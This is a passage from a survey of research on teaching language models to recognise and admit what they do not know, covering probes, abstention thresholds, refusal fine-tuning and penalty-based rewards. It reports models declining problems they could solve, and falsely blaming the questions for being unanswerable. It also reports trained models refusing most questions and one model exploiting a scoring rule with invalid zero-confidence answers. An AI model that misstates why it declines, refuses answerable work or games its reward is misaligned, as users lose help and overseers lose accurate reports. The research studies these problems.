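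Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found that models were no better than other models at predicting whether their own answers would be correct. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer correctly on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. Alone, these figures are weak evidence, since Llama got 78.3% of the questions right and a program that always predicted a correct answer would have done about as well. But the researchers found the same pattern in other models and without this training.

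They also trained Qwen3 8B on records of which questions eight models had answered correctly. It predicted with 82.0% accuracy whether Llama 3.1 8B would answer a question correctly, compared with 79.2% for a predictor trained only on Llama's own record. Having records of past performance seems to help a predictor more than being the model whose answers it is predicting.

Ashuach and colleagues argue that such comparisons can hide a real advantage. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own activations or another model's. Across all questions, the model's own activations gave little or no advantage. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe that detects whether Llama can answer a question will also predict fairly well whether Gemma can.

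The researchers therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Probes on the model's own activations now did about 5% better on factual questions, for every model and question set, but still had no advantage on mathematics. The factual advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew in the later ones, as one would expect if it came from retrieving a memory. All the probes were much less accurate on these questions than on the full set. The three main models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion weights.

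*Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026) tested a different kind of self-knowledge and also found that an outside model did better. It gave models records of their past behaviour and asked them to predict what they would do in tests. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with what they did. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same records, predicted the other models' behaviour with a correlation of 0.28.

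The evidence so far suggests that models have some private information about which facts they know, but that it is a small part of the total signal about what they know. This hardly matters for a system that only has to warn users about unreliable answers, because a warning from outside the model works as well. It matters more for teaching a model to report its own ignorance, because a model that has only learned which questions are hard will decline to give an obscure birthday it knows and will guess at a common fact it never learned.

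### The objection that models are indifferent to truth

Some philosophers think that talk of models knowing their limits rests on a mistaken view of what models do. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that language models are built to produce text that resembles human writing, so they are indifferent to truth even when their sentences happen to be true. They call this bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, in which a bullshitter, unlike a liar trying to hide the truth, doesn't care whether what he says is true. They dislike the word "hallucination" because it suggests that the model perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it.

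"ChatGPT is bullshit" distinguishes "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. The paper argues that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, and that whether it also produces hard bullshit depends on whether it can have intentions.

Probes and semantic entropy separate right answers from wrong ones better than chance on most question sets. This is evidence against Hicks and his co-authors if indifference to truth means that nothing inside the model varies with the truth of its answers. But they can accept this evidence, because their claim is about what the system is for. A thermometer's reading varies with the temperature, and no one would say that the thermometer cares about it. Semantic entropy even helps their case, since the model writes a confident guess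 even when its sampled answers conflict, and a separate program has to detect the conflict.

The familiar-name circuit is a better reply because its internal signal of ignorance does change the model's output. However, that signal tracks familiarity rather than truth, as the Karpathy example shows. None of these measurements can settle the philosophical question of whether a machine can care about truth. The practical question is whether the signal can control the output, which doesn't require the model to care about anything.

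### Acting on the signal from outside the model

A separate program can use the signal without retraining the model. The model writes an answer, the program computes an uncertainty score, and if the score is above a threshold, the user sees "I don't know" instead. With a lower threshold, the user sees fewer answers, and usually a smaller share of those answers are wrong. The hard part is choosing a threshold that keeps the error rate below a promised level.

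Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, use a set of calibration questions with known answers. For each possible threshold, they count the answers it would let through, $n$, and how many of those are wrong. Because the error rate in a sample may be low by luck, they add a safety margin:

$$\text{upper bound} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{2n}}$$

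Here $\gamma$ is the accepted risk that the bound is too low. If a threshold lets through 1,000 answers and 60 are wrong, the measured error rate is 6%. With $\gamma$ at 5%, the bound is 9.9%, so the threshold meets a target of 10%. If it lets through only 200 answers and 12 are wrong, the measured rate is still 6%, but the bound rises to 14.7% and the threshold fails. The method picks the highest threshold that passes. Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so the proof divides the accepted risk among them. The researchers also use a second formula with a tighter margin.

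With the tighter margin and a target of 5% errors on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered 72% of the questions and got 4.2% of those wrong. Without a threshold, its error rate was 11.5%. For Vicuna 7B, an older model, the method found no acceptable threshold in 99 of 100 random splits of the data, and in those cases it reports that the target is unattainable.

Conformal abstention, by Xu, Chen and colleagues, starts from the share of questions the system should answer. With 999 calibration questions and a target of 70%, the system answers a new question if its uncertainty score is no higher than the 700th-lowest calibration score. A new question from the same source is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the system has a 70% chance of answering it. This guarantee holds even if the score is a poor measure of uncertainty.

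A second guarantee sets a minimum probability that an answer the threshold keeps is right. Suppose the model gets 60% of the calibration questions right, and the threshold keeps 70% of all answers and at least 90% of the right ones. By Bayes' rule, a kept answer is right with a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.6 / 0.7, or about 77%. With a useless score, the threshold would keep only 70% of the right answers, and the bound would be 60%, no better than answering everything. The proof treats the 60% measured on the calibration questions as the model's true accuracy, but it is only an estimate, so this guarantee is approximate for small calibration sets.

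Both methods assume that new questions are "exchangeable" with the calibration questions, which in practice means they come from the same mix. If a company calibrates on customer-service questions and its users start asking about medicine, the guarantee no longer applies. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average error rate across all questions, so a system with a 5% error rate overall could be wrong on most questions about rare diseases if few people ask them.

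Whether an answer counts as "correct" also depends on the grading rule. For TriviaQA, Dong and Shinnou accepted any answer worded similarly enough to the reference answer, and by that rule Qwen2.5 7B was wrong on 12.5% of the questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, used a language model as the grader. Even among the 73% of answers with the lowest semantic entropy, Qwen2.5 7B was wrong on about 22%. Differences in prompts and test questions may explain some of this gap, but it suggests that the similarity rule was lenient.

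Zhang and colleagues compared outside thresholds with methods that train a model to abstain. They set each threshold so that coverage, the share of questions answered, matched the trained model's. They also tested a combination they call TAPS, which trains the model only to answer more accurately and leaves abstention to a probe and a threshold. The table gives the share of attempted answers that were wrong, averaged over three models and three sets of factual questions. The rows can't be compared because coverage differs between them.

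| Method that trains abstention | Its error rate | Original model with a semantic-entropy threshold | TAPS with a probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |

A threshold on the original model beat two of the three methods but lost to TruthRL, which uses reinforcement learning. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a threshold withholds 30 answers, of which 24 are wrong. That leaves 16 errors in 70 answers, or 23%. A method that also answers 70 questions can lower that rate by withholding more of the wrong answers or by getting more answers right in the first place. The researchers found that TruthRL's advantage came mainly from getting more answers right. Of the answers it withheld, 84.3% would have been wrong, almost the same as the 84.6% for semantic entropy.

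This result motivated TAPS. Compared with three versions of TruthRL trained with different rewards for abstaining, TAPS had an error rate 1.5 percentage points lower on average and won 17 of 27 comparisons. The lead is narrow, but TAPS also lets an operator change how cautious the system is by moving the threshold. By contrast, retraining TruthRL with a different reward changed its coverage by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings.

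TAPS retrains the model to answer more accurately, not to abstain. The retraining often weakened the model's own confidence signals, especially in Llama 3.1 8B, so the researchers had to refit the probe afterwards. They tested only models with 7 to 8 billion weights, on short factual questions.

A threshold is also limited to withholding answers. When a question leaves out something essential, like the dog's weight in the prednisone example, the model itself has to generate a clarifying question.

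## Training examples that teach a model to say it does not know

Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to write such a question itself, or to decline in its own words. For the prednisone question, the target reply is the same for every model, so a person can write it once. But for an obscure birthday, "I don't know" is the right target only for a model that can't recall the date. Developers therefore have to question the model first and base its training examples on its answers.

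### The Llama 3 recipe

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a procedure for this. Its guiding principle is that post-training should teach a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. The procedure has six steps:

1. Take a passage from the pretraining data.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about the passage.
3. Sample several answers to the question from Llama 3.
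4. Have Llama 3 grade each answer as right or wrong, using the passage as the reference.
5. Have Llama 3 grade how informative each answer is.
6. If the answers are consistently informative and wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal.

The table works through the steps for a well-known fact and for one about an imaginary village bridge.

| | A fact the model knows | A fact it doesn't know |
| --- | --- | --- |
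| Passage | Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911. | The bridge at Little Harrow opened in 1887. |
| Question | When did Curie win the chemistry prize? | When did the bridge at Little Harrow open? |
| Sampled answers | 1911, 1911, 1911, 1911 | 1874, 1902, 1891, 1874 |
| Right? | All four | None |
| Informative? | All four | All four, since each names a year |
| Training target | 1911 | "I don't know when that bridge opened." |

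The model must answer without seeing the passage because the aim is to find out what it can recall. The informativeness check picks out invented answers. If the model had replied that local archives might have the date, it would not have answered correctly, but it would not have invented anything either, so its reply would not need correcting.

Meta specifies a new reply only for facts the model doesn't know. For facts it does know, the natural target is a correct answer, because Meta wants the model to keep answering those questions. Meta's description of the recipe doesn't include the number of answers to sample, the cut-off for "consistently", or the target for a question the model gets right three times in ten. It also doesn't include how much the recipe reduced hallucination.

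The grades depend on the accuracy of the passages, and Meta acknowledges that pretraining data is sometimes wrong or inconsistent. Meta therefore also collected a small set of labelled examples on sensitive topics where false or contradictory statements are common.

Every question in this dataset is about a fact in the pretraining text. The unavoidable errors in Kalai and colleagues' theorems concern facts missing from that text, and the procedure can't produce questions about those. To cover them, the procedure relies on the model treating a fact it never read like one it read but didn't retain. This is plausible, since the model can recall neither.

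The examples also go out of date. Zhang and colleagues, who devised TAPS, point out that such labels are costly to collect and apply only to the version of the model that gave the answers. A larger model, or the same model after more training, might know when the bridge opened, and the old target would then teach it to say that it does not.

### Two early academic methods

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) ask the model each question once from an existing set with reference answers. They build a training example from the question, the reference answer, and a further question about whether the model is sure. The target reply is "I am sure" if the model's own answer matched the reference and "I am unsure" if it didn't. A variant sorts the questions without using reference answers. The model answers each question ten times, and the half with the most varied answers get "I am unsure".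 This variant generally did better.

The researchers tested R-Tuning on three models with 3 to 13 billion weights. They mainly measured average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons on single datasets. The largest gain was on MMLU, where LLaMA 13B scored 68.9 with R-Tuning and 51.9 with ordinary fine-tuning. Its two losses were both among the six comparisons on subjects left out of training. The researchers concluded from these and further tests on mixed datasets that refusal is a general skill that carries over to new tasks.

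Later results were less favourable. In the TAPS comparison, a semantic-entropy threshold beat R-Tuning in all nine combinations of model and question set. R-Tuning also made some models very cautious. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, answered only 15% of the questions in PopQA, which includes many about obscure subjects.

*Alignment for Honesty* compares several ways of turning sampled answers into training examples. The researchers sampled ten answers to each of 8,000 trivia questions from Llama 2 Chat 13B. In the simplest method, a question counts as known if at least one of the ten answers is right, and the target for every other question is a refusal. Two other methods add a confidence level, based on how many of the ten were right, to the answers on known questions. One gives it as a percentage and the other in words. A fourth method keeps all ten answers as separate examples and replaces the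 wrong ones with refusals, so a question the model gets right nine times in ten produces nine answers and one refusal.

The table shows results on new trivia questions. "Unknown questions declined" is the share declined among questions that neither the original model nor the new version answered correctly. "Known questions declined" is the share declined among questions the original model answered correctly.

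| Method | Unknown questions declined | Known questions declined | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
| Prompt that permits refusal, no training | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| Refusal if no sampled answer was right | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| The same, with confidence as a percentage | 61.1% | 12.4% | 69.8% |
| The same, with confidence in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
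| Refusals in proportion to wrong answers | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

Training the model to state its confidence in words worked better than the prompt on all three measures. Training it on refusals in proportion to its errors led it to decline the most questions it could not answer, but also nearly one in six of those it had been able to answer.

The training partly carried over to other questions. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023, which Llama 2 could not have learned about in training. The simplest method declined 34.2% of them, while the version with percentages declined 87.3%. On another set of factual questions, the method with proportional refusals declined 64.7% of the unknown ones, but also 24.4% of the known ones. The training did little harm to performance on other tasks, such as summarising and creative writing. GPT-4 rated the original model's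 replies 8.62 out of 10 for helpfulness, and the replies of two retrained versions 8.61 and 8.56.

### How ordinary examples encourage guessing

In *Alignment for Honesty*, the researchers also trained a copy of the model on the same 8,000 questions without refusals, giving the reference answer even where the model didn't know it. The model was unlikely to know the answers to about a quarter of these questions. They then tested this copy on 1,000 questions that the original model had answered correctly. It got 87.7% right, compared with 95.9% for the copy trained with the simplest refusal method. Training on facts the model didn't know had made it worse at questions it could already answer. The researchers suggest that forcing a model to answer beyond its knowledge teaches it to hallucinate.

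Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that models learn new facts slowly during fine-tuning and, as they learn them, give more wrong answers about facts they already knew. Meta cites this work to support its principle that post-training should not add knowledge.

Kang and colleagues (2024) argue that the replies in unfamiliar training examples set a model's default response to unfamiliar questions in general. When a model can't recall the answer to a training question, it can still learn what the target replies to such questions have in common. It learns to produce a plausible date or name if the targets are all dates and names, and to refuse if they are refusals. This would explain how training a model to refuse trivia questions could affect its answers about scientific papers.

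It also suggests a weakness in R-Tuning. For questions the model got wrong, R-Tuning trains it to write the correct answer and then say that it is unsure, so the model practises giving specific answers that it can't recall. Zhang, Diao and colleagues also tried replacing the answer with an expression of uncertainty, which avoids this problem.

### Training a model to state its confidence

A model with a 40% chance of being right can report this more precisely by stating its confidence than by refusing to answer. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) showed in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* that fine-tuning can teach a model to give useful confidence estimates. They trained GPT-3 on arithmetic problems, with target confidence levels based on how often it got each kind of problem right. Its estimates remained moderately well calibrated on other kinds of arithmetic.

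This method suits arithmetic because problems of the same kind are about equally hard. A model may know one person's birthday but not another's, so each factual question needs its own estimate.

Words are a more natural way to express confidence than percentages, but they are harder to grade. *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (2024) uses a fixed list of 16 expressions, from "certain" through "chances are about even" to "impossible", and a prompt that separates the expression from the claim so that each can be checked on its own. Users may still read the words differently, and few people could say whether "likely" or "probable" expresses more confidence.

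Training a model to state its confidence can also fail badly. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model, to state the probability that its answer was right. The training targets were the model's own judgements of whether each answer was true, adjusted using questions with known answers. In two of three training runs, the model stated 29% confidence for at least 98.9% of its answers.

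The Brier score still improved because the original model had been highly confident about almost everything. But a constant 29% can't help a user decide which answers to trust. The same method worked better on Qwen2.5 7B, which learned to use 14 different percentages. Showing only answers with a stated confidence above 75% scored better than abstaining on everything. Moon trained Qwen only once, so this is limited evidence that the method works on some models.

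### Whether the examples teach self-knowledge

A model trained on refusals may learn to recognise questions that look hard, without learning what it knows. In another experiment, Moon trained OLMo 3 to answer only if its probability of being right was above a threshold stated in the prompt. The training set had 2,276 trivia questions, with thresholds of 50% and 90%. A model that understood the rule would answer fewer questions as the threshold rose. A second version, trained once at four thresholds, came closer to this:

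| Threshold in the prompt | Answered after training at 50% and 90% | Answered after training at 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 17% | 64% |
| 50% | 31% | 27% |
| 75% | 1% | 5% |

At the 75% threshold, the first version declined about 19 in 20 of the questions that the original model had answered correctly with adjusted confidence above 75%. Only 3.3% of the training targets at the 90% threshold were answers, so the model may have learned that a high threshold almost always calls for a refusal.

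To test whether the model had learned about its own knowledge, Moon trained a control version on labels that showed what a different model knew. For OLMo 3, the control was just as good at choosing which questions to answer, and Moon concludes that the training had taught the model which questions are difficult in general. For Qwen2.5 7B, labels from the model itself worked slightly better. These results agree with evidence from probes that models have a little private information about what they know. They also suggest that questioning each model separately may be partly unnecessary, since examples made for one model can work nearly as well for another.

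A separate model trained on the same kind of labels also has trouble with new questions. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, labelled 8,000 of Qwen3 14B's answers to TriviaQA questions as right or wrong and trained a second copy of the model to predict the label. The system showed an answer only if the predicted chance that it was right exceeded a threshold. It answered 30.9% of new TriviaQA questions with an error rate of 14.5%, while a filter based on the original model's own confidence answered 20.2% with an error rate of 23.0%.

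On a different question set, NQ-Open, it still scored better than the filter. However, wrong answers lost points, and it scored worse than a system that declined every question. Labels from one set of trivia questions were therefore not enough to teach it to abstain reliably on another, even though the questions in both sets have short factual answers.

### Abstention caused by the wording of the prompt

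A trained model may also abstain because of how someone words a question. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three commercial models logic problems and asked whether each conclusion was true or false, given the premises. All the problems had a definite answer. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. On one set of problems, GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 23.2%.

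Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect. One model's output included the explanation that it would use the word "as a placeholder for uncertainty". By contrast, adding "Unknown" to four-option exam questions lowered accuracy by at most 4.2 points.

Not all of these abstentions were mistaken. When the researchers removed the "Unknown" option and asked the same questions again, the models got about 66% right. The researchers take this as evidence that the models could have answered, but guessing alone would give 50%, and a model that could solve a third of the problems and guessed on the rest would get about 67%. A separate program classified the models' written reasoning as supporting the right answer in 40.6% of the cases where they chose "Unknown". Together, these results suggest that the models could solve between a third and two fifths of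 the problems they declined, and were unsure of the others.

However, the models gave misleading reasons for declining. When asked why they had chosen "Unknown", they attributed 94.6% to 100% of these choices to the question being unanswerable rather than to their own inability. Ling and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning is partly responsible, because it rewards the same reply when a question has no answer and when it is merely too hard. Among the smaller Gemma 4 models they tested, instruction-tuned versions chose "Unknown" more often than pretrained-only versions, but this gap largely closed in the bigger models. If their explanation is right, training examples should use different replies for the two cases, such as "the premises don't settle this" and "I can't work this out".

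Developers can also prompt a model to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, made models abstain more on unanswerable questions without causing many more unnecessary refusals, but they doubt that it fixes the underlying lack of reasoning about uncertainty.

Moon's results support that doubt. Twelve versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion weights abstained on 20% of questions when prompted to answer only if they were at least 75% likely to be right. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. With that line included, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point.

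Wording can also undo abstention that a model has learned, even when the user only wants a shorter reply. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before each question, the version of OLMo 3 trained at two thresholds answered 93% to 94% of questions at the 75% threshold, up from 1%. The version trained at four thresholds also went back to answering 93%.

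## Rewards that make admitting uncertainty pay

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from the scores its own replies receive, so it needs no examples of refusals. Whether it learns to abstain depends largely on how the score for "I don't know" compares with the score for a wrong answer.

### When answering pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $L$ points. A model with probability $p$ of being right can expect to score $p - L(1-p)$ by answering. This beats the zero it would get for abstaining only when

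$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

For a model with a 60% chance of being right, the best choice depends on the penalty:

| Error penalty $L$ | Confidence threshold | Expected score for answering at $p$ = 0.6 | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | Abstain |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, even a blind guess at a birthday scores better on average than abstaining. A developer who wants a model to answer only when its confidence is above a threshold $t$ can set the penalty $L$ to $t/(1-t)$, which is 9 for a threshold of 90%.

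The formula describes the best behaviour for a model that knows $p$, but training has to find that behaviour by trial and error. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples several replies to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains why a right-or-wrong reward works against abstention under GRPO. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, every reply gets the same score and the model learns nothing. If the group also contains a right answer, the abstentions and wrong answers score below average, and training makes both rarer.

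With a penalty of $L = 1$, however, three wrong answers and one abstention average −0.75, so the abstention scores above average and becomes more likely. If right answers outnumber wrong ones, the average is above zero and the abstention becomes less likely. Training thus pushes the model towards abstaining on questions where fewer than half of its attempts succeed, which is the 50% threshold from the formula.

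Terven and colleagues point out that if every sampled reply attempts an answer, the group contains no abstention to reinforce, however large the penalty. A model must therefore sometimes say "I don't know" before this kind of training can encourage it to do so.

### What ordinary rewards do to confidence

Many requests have no answer that a program can check. For these, developers often train a reward model to predict which of two replies people would prefer, and use its predictions as the score. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites research showing that reward models often give higher scores to confident replies, whether or not they are correct. A correct reply that expresses uncertainty can therefore score lower than a wrong reply that sounds confident.

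OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 became less well calibrated in post-training, with its expected calibration error on a subset of the MMLU exam questions rising from 0.007 to 0.074. Moon found a similar shift in four newer families of open models. Their overconfidence on exam questions, measured as confidence minus accuracy, grew by 9.3 percentage points between supervised fine-tuning and the next stage, which trains on preferences between replies.

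The damage varies, though. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5 7B on the same maths problems. One copied a stronger model's worked solutions, another was trained by reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, and the third wrote its own solutions while a stronger model corrected it word by word. They measured confidence by how strongly each model favoured a few options for the next word.

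Reinforcement learning made the model's confidence before reasoning worse than chance at predicting which problems it would solve. The AUROC fell from 0.594 to 0.320, so the model was usually more confident on the problems it would fail. After reasoning, however, the version trained with reinforcement learning had the most useful confidence of the three. Voting among only its most confident 10% of solutions raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, while the same filter lowered accuracy for the other two versions. The early measurement depends on a single next word, so it may partly reflect how the model habitually opens a solution. But a system that uses confidence to decide whether to attempt a question would have to rely on that early measurement.

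Right-or-wrong rewards can also reduce abstention. In AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in maths and science, the subjects such training usually covers. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) reports that standard reinforcement learning could cut the rate at which models refused unanswerable maths problems by more than 80%. Making such problems 10% of the training data, with "I don't know" as the correct answer, restored much of the lost abstention with little loss of accuracy.

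One way to reward admitting uncertainty is to keep the right-or-wrong reward and add questions for which abstaining counts as the right answer. This works for a maths problem with a missing number, because nobody can solve it. But a question about an obscure person's birthday would need a separate label for each model, because some models may know the answer and others may not.

### Making wrong answers cost points

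A three-valued reward avoids the labelling. The trainer only needs to know the correct answer, and the model learns from its own successes and failures when it is better to abstain. Wei and colleagues gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. A larger language model graded the answers.

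| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Without documents* | | | | |
| Original model | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% | −4 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% | −14 |
| Three-valued reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% | 22 |
| *With documents* | | | | |
| Original model | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 21 |
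| Three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37 |

The right-or-wrong reward produced the most correct answers but almost eliminated abstention. Without documents, the three-valued reward cut wrong answers by nearly two thirds compared with the original model and lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. On a set of hard questions that almost no version could answer, even with documents, the model trained with the three-valued reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the one trained with the right-or-wrong reward answered nearly all of them incorrectly.

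The behaviour carried over to question sets not used in training. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, wrong answers fell from 53.9% to 18.9% without documents, while right answers fell only from 34.0% to 33.2%. On school maths problems, wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and accuracy rose slightly. A version instead fine-tuned on refusals abstained on 91.3% of the same maths problems. But on MuSiQue, the hardest of the factual sets, the model trained with three values still gave twice as many wrong answers as right ones without documents, so it would have scored better by abstaining on everything.

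Wei and colleagues also tried giving half a point for an abstention, or taking half a point away. By the same arithmetic as before, the bonus raises the threshold from 50% to 75%, and the deduction lowers it to 25%. The model abstained on 33.7% of questions with the bonus, 24.0% with the neutral reward and 15.4% with the deduction. The researchers concluded that the neutral reward was best because it had the highest net score. But net score counts an abstention as zero. If each abstention counted for half a point, the version trained with the bonus would score 51.6 and the neutral version 49.2. The best reward depends on how much a wrong answer harms the person who receives it.

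Another variant gave a full point for abstaining on questions that the original model had got wrong in all 256 attempts. This lowered the net score from 37 to 33. The researchers suggest that these labels went out of date as training changed what the model could answer, a problem that refusal examples share.

### Choosing the size of the penalty

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, varied the penalty to see whether it would control how cautious a model was. They first trained Qwen3 1.7B on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, 2 or 5, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the model abstained on 5% to 10% of easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of hard ones.

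A penalty of 20 made the model abstain on every puzzle. With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles about 80 steps into training but on only 10% by step 300, while abstention on hard puzzles stayed above 95%. It had apparently learned first to avoid answering, and then which puzzles it could safely answer.

They repeated the experiment with a larger model, Qwen3.5 4B, on competition maths problems. The last two columns of the table give the score per 100 problems with a penalty of 1 or 10 points for each wrong answer.

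| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 60 | 35 |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the wrong answers and lost one correct answer per hundred problems. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 avoided 3.5 more errors per hundred problems but lost about 25 correct answers, which is worthwhile only where errors are very harmful. Training and use matched less closely than the table suggests. The model trained for a given penalty scored best at three of the five penalties, and a model trained for a neighbouring penalty scored slightly higher at the other two.

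The models can also work in sequence. A question goes first to the most cautious model, and if that model abstains, the question goes to the next. On the maths problems, this method gave 90.0% right answers and 10.0% wrong ones, with an average of 1.6 queries per problem. No problem went unanswered, because the last model never abstains. Stopping one model earlier left 4.6% of problems unanswered and reduced the wrong answers to 6.9%.

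Training one model to adjust to the penalty stated in its prompt would be more convenient, but so far this has worked poorly. Mohamadi and colleagues trained such a model on penalties from 0 to 10. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points as the penalty increased, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. It did slightly worse than a model trained on the average penalty alone, which suggests that it treated the changing penalty mostly as noise. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a short preliminary run. The model abstained about as often whatever threshold the prompt specified, and it abstained too much even when the prompt set no penalty for errors. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes a training method,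 RLEC, to solve this problem.

### Rewarding an accurate statement of confidence

The alternative is to have the model state its confidence and leave the threshold to the user. *Beyond Binary Rewards* calls its version of this RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, answers, analyses its own uncertainty, and then states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

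$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score for a single answer. A right answer earns $1 - (1-q)^2$, or $2q - q^2$, and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p(2q - q^2) - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on $q$, and it is smallest when $q = p$. The expected reward is therefore highest, at $p^2$, when the model reports its true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, the expected reward is 0.36 for reporting 60%, 0.20 for reporting 100% and 0 for reporting 0%.

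Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right, so it doesn't have to trade accuracy against candour. If it assigns one date a 60% chance and another a 30% chance, the first earns 0.36 and the second at most 0.09.

Both terms are necessary. With the Brier term alone, an honest answer at 60% confidence would earn −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would earn zero. The choice of scoring rule also matters. With a logarithmic rule in place of the Brier score, an honest answer at 50% would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, again less than a deliberate error. This explains why the model in the toy task learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence. The Brier score avoids the problem because its penalty for a single answer cannot exceed the 1 point available for being right.

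Wu and colleagues show that this reward is closely related to the three-valued one. Suppose the system shows an answer only if the stated confidence $q$ is at least the user's threshold $t$. Rescale the rewards so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1, and an abstention $2t-1$, which keeps the break-even point at $t$. Now average over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A right answer is shown for thresholds up to $q$ and withheld above it, so it earns

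$$\int_0^q 1\,dt + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2q - q^2$$

The same calculation for a wrong answer gives $-q^2$. These are the RLCR rewards, so training on stated confidence amounts to training for every penalty at once, without requiring the model to adjust to a penalty given in its prompt.

### Results and transfer

*Beyond Binary Rewards* tests the method on Qwen2.5 7B. The training set had 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with eight paragraphs of text. For some questions, the researchers had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer. They also tested the model on six other datasets covering trivia, common sense, science and maths.

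| Version of Qwen2.5 7B | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other sets | Calibration error on six other sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

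On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error, with a loss of about one point of accuracy. On the other sets, the right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse than before training, while RLCR halved the original error to 0.21. That is still large, since a model with that error might give 80% confidence to answers that are right only 59% of the time. On unfamiliar questions, the model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right.

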